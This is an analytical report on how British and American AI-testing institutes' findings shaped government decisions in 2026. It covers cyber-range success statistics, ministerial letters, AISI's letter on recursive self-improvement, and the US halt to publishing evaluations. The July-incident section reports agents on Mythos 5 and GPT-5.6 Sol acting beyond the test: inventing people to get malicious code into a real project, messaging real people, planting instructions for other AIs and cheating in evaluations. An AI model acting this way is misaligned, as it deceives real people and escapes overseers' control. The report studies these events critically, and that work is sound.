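The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the April version had failed it. AISI had cautioned against taking this failure as a sign that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the office part of the network.

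### What ten attempts can establish

One completion shows that a model can finish the attack, but estimating how often it does takes many more attempts, so the ranges in the last column of the table are wide.

They don't come from the margin-of-error formula in the first section, which breaks down with so few attempts. For a model that fails ten times out of ten, that formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never succeed. Statisticians use the Wilson interval instead. It collects every true success rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising:

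(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Three successes in ten attempts give (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%. AISI did not publish these intervals for the range, but anyone can calculate them from its counts.

The completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If the three successes had fallen at random among the two models' 20 attempts, all three would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The averages of 22 and 16 steps are better evidence because they also count attempts that stopped partway, but AISI's chart shows only the best and worst run for each model, with no margin of error for the averages.

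The increase from three completions to six is even weaker evidence. If nine successes were spread at random among 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur more than a third of the time. An official who said in May that Mythos had doubled its success rate would have drawn too strong a conclusion from three additional completions.

A precise success rate matters less to a defender than whether attacks ever succeed, because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, five tries at a 30% success rate give an 83% chance of at least one success, and five tries at 11% give a 44% chance. Ten attempts are enough to detect a change from "never" to "sometimes".

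### A network with nobody defending it

The argument about repeated tries holds only if failure has no consequences for the attacker. That's true in the range, which had no active defenders in this test either. A company's security team may detect a clumsy first attempt and prevent another.

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders had a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps and shut the attack down whenever they did. About 19% of attacks would finish unnoticed, so a 30% success rate would fall to about 6%. The real chance of detection is unknown, and a model might act more carefully if it had signs that defenders were watching, so the actual success rate could be higher or lower than 6%.

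AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and it later reached much the same conclusion about Kimi K3. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, compared the model to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper. He also thought the evaluation had brought realism to an overheated debate.

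Once several models can finish an undefended range, it no longer separates the strongest from the rest, so AISI planned new ranges with monitoring and live response.

### The ministers' letter to business

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders on 15 April. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They did not mention that AISI's tests had no defenders, which a company director would need to know to judge the risk to a defended network.

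The ministers also wrote that, in AISI's assessment, the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI's post on Mythos does not include this figure. In May the institute published a doubling time of 4.7 months, but only for the length of hacking tasks. Doubling every four months would mean an eightfold increase over a year, compared with almost sixfold at 4.7 months.

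The closest published match to the ministers' number is AISI's analysis of data from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of software tasks AI models can complete. That analysis gave 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. Kendall and Jarvis may have seen a newer internal estimate for hacking, but their readers could not check this.

The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under Cyber Essentials (a government-backed scheme for basic protections), and sign up for warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They said these modest steps were the same ones the government already recommended against ordinary attacks. The test result made the advice more urgent but did not change it. That is reasonable, because a test on a range full of known weaknesses gives companies a reason to fix such weaknesses.

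AISI's work could have influenced their decision to write, since the timing fits and they named one of its results. But they opened the passage with Anthropic's announcement, and also mentioned that OpenAI had the night before expanded its programme for giving security professionals access to its models. Either announcement might have been enough to prompt them without AISI. By the rule in the first section, this is conceptual use at most.

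### The cyber agency and the regulators

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was already working with AISI before Mythos arrived. They had written a joint post on how defenders could use AI to harden systems and detect threats, which AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces. Wired-GOV's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that NCSC head Richard Horne published a letter in the Financial Times to coincide with the ministers' letter. In a companion blog post, he argued that models good at finding flaws could end up helping security. By late November the NCSC was telling Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

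Ofcom, the communications regulator, went further than the ministers in one respect, because it was writing to companies with legal security duties. On 21 April, Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate action. She expected them to follow the NCSC's advice and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress.

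Natalie Black's letter linked to AISI's evaluation and described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities. Six days earlier, two ministers had called the model "substantially" more capable, based on the same tests. AISI's text partly supports both descriptions. It reports "continued improvement" on the short tasks and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. Despite using the milder adverb, Black went on to call the change "a clear escalation".

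Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber ...", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Five days after that report, an industry group that the Bank convenes said financial firms were "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

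On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement with a more worried tone. They wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and worked faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They did not name AISI, whose cyber range results would not have supported the whole claim. AISI's post on Mythos estimates how long a human expert would take, but gives no human success rate to compare with the model's three in ten. The authorities asked firms to fix flaws faster and consider automated defences, but added in a note that they did not intend to create new expectations.

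AISI's results are easier to find in the Bank's later documents. A summary of the July Financial Stability Report by the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) says the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought advances since December 2025 had raised the risks to financial stability, and cites AISI's testing in the same passage. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) quotes the Bank's warning that models are increasingly able to exploit flaws "at greater scale and over multiple stages". The range simulates multi-stage attacks, which the short tasks can't show.

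Bailey also cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in a footnote to the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee. He used it to support a claim that the model was a step change, and explained that longer and more complex software tasks are closely linked to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. This is the best British example of conceptual use in these documents, because a central bank changed how it described a risk to the financial system and cited the test that helped to show why.

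Regulators may later make instrumental use of AISI's results. The Bank and its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, planned to consult on how banks manage cyber risk, and UK Finance took the July report as a sign that firms might get less time to fix vulnerabilities. If the final rules shorten a deadline and the regulators cite AISI's results to justify the new one, that would be strong evidence of instrumental use. The consultation alone is weak evidence, because the regulators could have planned it for other reasons.

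The UK government's cyber coordination centre also mentioned AISI's evaluations in *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government case study of using frontier models to defend public services. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, cited AISI's short-task results in a bulletin on financial risk. The bulletin reported a 68.6% success rate for Mythos at expert level, compared with 73% in AISI's April post. AISI may have changed the tasks or the number of attempts, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

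Bailey's reference to AISI in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* is symbolic. He reassured readers that Britain was "well placed" because it had AISI and the NCSC, but he gave no findings from either.

### What happened in July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. AISI was using the runs, which involved seven models, to compare an old cyber range with a new one. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

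Most of them were part of one effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages to real people and left instructions where other AI systems might follow them. AISI found no resulting harm.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They stopped the evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI told the code-hosting site GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agents had left there, and published an account of the incident on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that another independent tester disclosed incidents the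 same day.

Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned behaviour occurred in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of 35 Sol runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. Wilson intervals would be misleading for these rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so the first bad run made later ones more likely.

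AISI warned against treating the rates as a forecast for ordinary use, citing its test set-up. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This mistake does not explain all the misbehaviour, because other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The prompt named some systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but it did not tell the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

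### Narayan's version

Narayan gave The Indian Express a short statement the day after AISI published its account. The statement was close enough to AISI's account that the differences are easy to miss.

- **"Deliberate, deceptive actions."** AISI wrote of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. An agent that thinks the maintainer is a character in an exercise is doing something different from one that knows he is real. AISI called its evidence on this point mixed.
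- **"The actions failed."** AISI wrote that the most serious attempts failed, and that some other actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.
- **"AISI caught it and stopped it quickly."** AISI did act within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun three days before, and a volunteer outside the institute had turned down the malicious code.
- The tested versions were not available to the public. This matches AISI's account, which makes the same point more than once.

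Narayan then said that identifying new behaviour and sharing the findings "is exactly what AISI was set up to do", and that Britain needed a world-leading organisation to test AI. His quoted statement leaves out the open internet access, the faulty prompt and the lack of live monitoring. AISI had already given a similarly favourable account in its own report, writing that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and that it had uncovered it in "a controlled evaluation".

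### Whether the failure counts in AISI's favour

Other responses to the report were more critical. Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* interpreted it as a sign of lax safeguards around agent testing. In *Incident Report* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that a government institute had accidentally attacked other organisations while running models with their safety filters off. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, some commentators suspected the incident was a stunt to show off the models. This is hard to reconcile with the report, in which AISI blames its own decisions at length.

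The incident is good evidence that capable agents need testing. It was the first time AISI had seen a model try to deceive real people unprompted, and AISI had logs of it. Because AISI ran both companies' models in the same set-up, it could also see that one misbehaved far more often than the other, which neither company would normally find out on its own.

The incident is evidence that the behaviour is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that AISI tests safely. AISI had not designed the evaluation to look for this behaviour, and staff noticed it only because general security monitoring picked up odd traffic. The people who received the messages had not agreed to take part in an experiment. By AISI's own account, the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

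On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI reported in a post that it had found cheating by agents in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This gave it some reason to ask what agents might do with open internet access. AISI admitted that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

AISI deserves credit for its openness. Within a week of the alert, it had published the number of runs, the models involved and its own errors, alongside a 35-page technical report. Some of the activity had taken place in public on GitHub, so complete secrecy was never likely, but AISI could easily have released much less. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents that summer, and Anthropic had found its three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. AISI's openness therefore doesn't show that only a government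 body would have found or admitted such an incident.

Narayan's argument for having a tester holds up, but his praise for how this test went leaves out facts needed to judge it. If a failure is treated as proof of usefulness, nothing can count against the institute, because people could cite a test without incident as evidence that it is careful and an accident as evidence that it is needed.

### The committee's letter and AISI's changes

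On 4 September, Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan for the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. She asked about voluntary commitments, what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, whether those requirements were adequate, and how confident the government was in developers' testing before release. She asked for a reply by 18 September.

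She did not mention AISI's incident, which was a month old by then. Her question about reporting also applies to that incident, and a parliamentary committee can question a government institute more easily than an American company. Parliament has good reason to ask who decides that a government test may touch the live internet, and who must be told when it goes wrong. She asked only about OpenAI, which left Narayan's account of AISI unchallenged in that exchange.

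AISI promised finer control over what agents can reach from its cyber ranges, which its other evaluations already had. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. AISI also said it would add monitoring that can block an agent during a test, check that each task can be solved by the intended route, and search past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

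This is the clearest instrumental use of an AISI finding in this part of the record, and AISI itself was the one using it. The finding came before the decision, and the report names it. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the old risk, which is good evidence that it would have carried on without the finding.

The incident also led AISI to start testing models for unsanctioned attacks. In late September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks of the same general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI had also said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently and was still settling the scope. An outside review could test whether AISI has understood its mistakes, which its own report can't establish.

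## The institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

On Sunday 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (AI Security Institute, 2026) that AI could soon speed up its own development and that nobody could yet be sure of controlling the result. Burnham's office published the four-page letter the next afternoon. AISI usually publishes test results, but this letter gives its directors' opinion about the future, so there is no success rate or margin of error to check. The weight it deserves depends on what evidence they had and how far they went beyond it.

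### The argument

According to a summary of the letter in Inc. Russia (2026), the Russian edition of an American business magazine, the directors wrote that using AI to develop the next generation of models could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. If the trend continued, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one without human involvement, and that one builds the next. Changes that used to take years might then take far less time. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, the directors wrote that the prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

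A second argument does not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any errors those systems miss could affect later models.

The directors also worried about secrecy. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments and outside researchers may therefore learn late what AI can do. This is a problem for AISI's pre-deployment tests, because by the time of a test the developer may already have spent months using the model to build its successor.

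AI developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. AISI offered a modest remedy, saying it would publish draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

### Whose evidence it was

The directors drew on three years of AISI's work, data shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and independent research organisations to support different parts of their argument.

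| Claim | Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Current safety techniques have significant limitations | Three years of research on models' abilities, behaviour and safeguards | AISI |
| AI is doing more of the work of AI research | Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Researchers are handing more work to AI agents | The average OpenAI researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day early in the year | OpenAI |
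| Progress could speed up substantially in 2027 | A forecast from these trends | The directors' judgement |
| Capabilities could outrun oversight and control | No direct measurement | The directors' judgement |

AISI's work is strongest on safeguards. Its testers had found jailbreaks for every system they examined for the Trends Report, and in July its staff had taken three days to notice that agents were acting against real people. The directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. A testing body is well placed to make that claim, because it is about what researchers have failed to show. No test of today's models could establish the stronger claim that the techniques will fail.

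The letter then moves to self-improvement, where it relies mainly on company figures. Anthropic had published the 26% figure in September and noted that its own models had made the ratings. Anthropic also said AI was substantially involved in more than 90% of its research work, but had recorded no case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

OpenAI estimated that its researchers' use of agents in September, at the prices it charges customers, would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. This measures how much the researchers use agents, but it is weak evidence of how much they benefit from them. An agent that succeeds on its tenth attempt costs about ten times as much as one that succeeds on its first.

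The figures on agent work are better evidence for the argument about checking. A researcher who spent all day reviewing six days' worth of agent work would have about 80 minutes for each of those days. Early in the year, the same researcher would have had two hours for every hour of agent work. Reviewing work is usually faster than doing it, so people may still be keeping up, but with far less time to spare than in January.

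Outside research also relies partly on the companies. Earlier in November, METR had published a study, commissioned by Anthropic, of how fast the company was improving its models. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic had made two years' progress on benchmarks in one year. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors.

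The directors acknowledged that many of their statistics came from developers' internal assessments, but that caveat is easy to overlook once the figures appear in an official letter. A minister who quoted the 26% figure as an AISI finding would be repeating a company's assessment of its own work.

### How sure the directors were

Their conclusion, which begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", is that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to supervise and control it if nothing changes. It includes no probability, so a reader who put the chance at 5% and one who put it at 60% could both agree with it, though they would probably want very different policies.

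The directors gave reasons why progress might not speed up. Computing power is scarce, developers may run short of new training data, and AI systems still cannot interpret ambiguous results on their own.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, done one after another. If AI did 26 of them instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. If half the tasks needed a person to interpret the results, the project could never go more than twice as fast, however good AI became at the rest. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 of the tasks completely. Anthropic's report that AI is involved in more than 90% of its work does not mean AI does 90% of the tasks completely, because people still do part of most of them.

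The example favours the directors by leaving out how AI can also shorten the tasks that people still do. A low share of fully automated tasks therefore does not rule out a large speed-up.

### What happened to the hedges

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, questioned Burnham on 30 November. He read out the directors' conclusion, including the words "highly uncertain", so MPs heard the institute's actual position.

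In his own words, Burnham went further than the directors' conclusion. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026) quotes him telling the committee that "we're at the tipping point" beyond which AI could do significant harm. The directors' conclusion mentions no tipping point, and saying we are at one implies more knowledge of the timing than they claimed. Burnham also told the committee that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

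10 Downing Street dropped more of the uncertainty in its press release, which it published ten minutes before the letter. The release cautiously describes AI development with "little or no human" involvement as something that it "looks like we could be approaching". But it omits the phrase "highly uncertain", the possible obstacles to progress, and the fact that Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous development. It also quotes Burnham saying, without qualification, that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

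The press changed the wording again. The Associated Press wrote that the institute believed this "though is not certain", which sounds close to the original but conveys much more confidence, since someone who is 95% sure is also not certain. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* kept "could" and the condition that current trends continue, but left out the directors' uncertainty. *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), on the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, printed a shorter version of the conclusion as a direct quotation from Burnham, without the hedge.

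Burnham's office published the institute's letter, so anyone could compare the versions, whereas Kyle's listeners in Munich in 2025 could not check the AISI results he cited. Burnham also set out his position in a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), which his office published that evening.

### The measures announced with it

Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. He also proposed that the G20 agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street listed four guardrails for the compact.

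- **Control.** AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts should be able to verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI should serve science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

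The first three closely match the problems in the letter. But Burnham had been moving this way since September, which weakens the match as evidence of the letter's influence. Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas*, a Lithuanian newspaper report, quotes him promising that month to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency. He was already seeking a single set of global principles and standards for transparency, access and safety. The letter may have sharpened the compact, but it could not have prompted the idea.

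The £500 million in the Budget for AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils also came before the letter. The Cabinet committee is a more likely case of instrumental use. Burnham announced it the day after the date on the letter, and No 10 presented it as new. But No 10 did not say that the letter had prompted it, and by September Burnham had already given his AI minister, Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table. A draft plan from before the letter would help to show whether the government already intended to set up the committee.

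### Other reasons for the timing

Burnham had several other reasons to speak about AI that Monday. On the Saturday, the day before the letter's date, he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. He asked both what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace, and what governments should do. No 10 attributed his view of the danger to these conversations as well as to AISI. The two sources are not independent, because AISI's directors had used Anthropic's data. If Amodei told Burnham that research was accelerating, a letter from AISI making the same claim and citing Anthropic would not be separate confirmation.

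The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which had forced some of the department's services offline the week before, was a more obvious prompt. No 10 wrote that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools, and that investigations were continuing. Burnham also told the committee that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

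The attack probably explains much of the rest of the package better than the letter does. Burnham ordered an investigation into its cause and a review of every department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. Weak government networks need these measures whether or not AI becomes able to improve itself.

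Company statements added to the pressure. Amodei published an essay the same day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed hours later with their own call for limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Neither company's statement shows that it had coordinated with Downing Street, although Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier.

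The letter's date suggests that AISI wrote it with the hearing in mind. No 10 said that Burnham had asked AISI to publish it, but not who had first suggested writing it. If his staff asked for it to support a speech they were already preparing, the government's use of the letter was partly symbolic, even if the directors' views were sincere.

Burnham's position had clearly changed since the summer. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" but added that AI could also make the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. By November he was talking about machines that build themselves. This is good evidence that his understanding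 of the problem had changed, and he quoted AISI when explaining it. The record supports at most conceptual use of the institute's evidence, with the letter as one of several causes of the change.

### Reactions

Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact on human control, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. British commentators focused more on the politics. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought Burnham had become "truly exercised" about AI only after both the DWP attack and the letter, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street felt it had to show it had "a grip on the issue".

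Others thought the response too weak. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider requiring laboratories to be transparent as a condition of operating in the country, because they were unlikely to open up voluntarily. Amodei also asked for more than AISI's directors had, although he was addressing Congress. He wanted compulsory risk assessments and independent audits, and government power to halt the development or release of a model. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would directly slow the loop that worries AISI. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

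A company's chief executive asked for stronger controls than the government's safety testers did, but AISI is part of a department whose ministers have argued against a binding law. Its directors could hardly have called for one in a letter that the Prime Minister was about to publish. Their support for voluntary standards is therefore weak evidence that they think such standards are enough.

The main sceptical arguments addressed related claims rather than the letter itself. Salvaggio, writing 12 days before the letter, called recursive self-improvement a speculative concept and noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company gains if investors believe that its models speed up research. This is a good reason to discount the 26% figure, but it doesn't apply to AISI's findings about safeguards, which are unflattering to the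 companies.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. He argued that the costs would fall hardest on businesses running many small custom models. No 10 did not specify which developers the Manchester Compact's independent checks would cover. If they covered every developer, the same objection could apply. The objection is much weaker against standards that cover only the few companies able to automate their own research.

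## The American halt to publication and the limits on access in 2026

Burnham's office published AISI's letter the day after its date. In the United States, White House officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to press reports, and in early November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. An unpublished finding can still change a decision, but outsiders cannot check how the testers reached it and have to trust the official who cites it. Weiss accepted the political use of research on condition that all sides could see it, but only the government could see these findings.

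### A director, a web page and an order

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026, and the White House asked him to resign four days later. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head.

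On 5 May, under Fall, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the page was gone by 11 May. Visitors got an error message and later a redirect to CAISI's site. Neither Commerce nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. In June the Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the notice down while they finished an executive order.

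The administration was divided over who should test models. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, May 2026) described a dispute between Commerce officials and national security aides over a plan to give the intelligence agencies a bigger role, which one source called a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identified a third, pro-industry faction and reported that Trump had scrapped an earlier order at the last minute.

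On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It assigns the testing of models' hacking abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the Pentagon. Commerce is not on that list, although the three lead agencies must consult it, through the director of NIST, while they set up the process. The order never mentions CAISI.

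Companies take part voluntarily. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Trump specified that the order should not be read as creating a mandatory licence. He told the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but made no provision for telling the public.

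The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined and did not make clear which organisations would do the technical work. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, but on 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it. The two institutes' 2024 reports had given the public scores without a threshold. Under the new arrangement, officials were to have a threshold, but the public had no access to either the threshold or the scores.

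### The instruction to stop

The Journal reported on 9 June that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally. The order contains no such instruction and the Journal's sources were anonymous, so no public text states which reports the halt covers or when it ends.

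The administration has said little in public to justify the halt. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued that model evaluations should give more weight to security. There are plausible reasons for secrecy. A hostile state could use detailed reports on models' hacking skills to learn which American model is most worth stealing and which of its safeguards fail. The NSA may also want to build tests from attack methods that it would never disclose, which a classified process allows.

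These are good reasons for keeping jailbreaks, attack code and test questions secret, but they apply much less to scores. That spring, AISI had published success rates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed how often the models took over a simulated network but not how to take over a real one. The order also dealt only with hacking, whereas CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks too. The reported reason was temporary as well, since the order's 60 days ran out on 1 August, three months before the Associated Press found that the center was still not publishing.

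The halt had gaps. On 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. It reported the Chinese model's results by name and compared them with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which it did not name. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, CAISI had still named GPT-5.5 as the American leader. Publishing this way could serve to protect American models from thieves or to advertise American superiority, so the pattern doesn't show which motive was at work.

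FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, made with the center and published on 28 October. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and reported that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale ran the tests and announced the results, and the public has only the company's account of them, although a government body's name is attached.

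### Forty evaluations, few of them public

In the notice that it later deleted, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then, CAISI had published reports on at least seven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, three DeepSeek models from 2025, V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. If that list is complete and each model counts as one evaluation, CAISI had published about one in six of its evaluations. Of the seven models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are American, and the reports on both date from 2024.

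The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The new agreements, which predated the order, moved further towards secrecy by allowing testing in classified settings. CAISI could therefore have stopped publishing on its own before the June instruction.

Readers can conclude little about an institute's evaluations when it publishes only a small share of them. Suppose an institute has run 40 evaluations and published seven, four of which found safeguards that failed. If readers don't know how the institute chose the seven, the failure rate over all 40 could be anywhere from 10% (4 in 40), if every unpublished test went well, to about 93% (37 in 40), if every one went badly. If the institute had picked the seven at random, the Wilson interval from the discussion of AISI's cyber tests would narrow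 the range to about 25% to 84%. Without random selection, the range would widen to between 5% and 96% if the institute ran 40 more evaluations and published none of them.

CAISI never promised to publish every evaluation of a certain kind, whatever the result. Such a promise would remove the problem without revealing any test questions.

### What members of Congress asked for

Ted Budd, the Republican senator who had pressed Lutnick about DeepSeek in 2025, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. His office's press release of 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), at first credited "a coalition of bipartisan Senators". The office later changed the text to name only Budd, whose signature is the only one on the letter.

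In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd agreed with the administration about the security risks and praised the NSA's expertise. He asked officials to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He cited the DeepSeek evaluation and argued that open findings help other researchers. The assessment of Kimi K3, published four weeks later, gave him much of what he wanted, but it disclosed almost nothing about any particular American model.

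Five Senate Democrats, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, after the government had blocked and then restored two Anthropic models. In the letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they accepted that the government may have been responding to a real danger. They objected to standards that nobody outside the government could see, because companies and allies who cannot predict when they might lose access to an American model may switch to Chinese ones.

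The senators asked which agencies judge a model's risk, what CAISI's role is, and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking. They also asked how a company could respond with its own technical evidence, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability too dangerous to allow. They did not ask for CAISI's reports. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This is a workable compromise on secrecy, because a government can publish its standard of proof while keeping the evidence classified.

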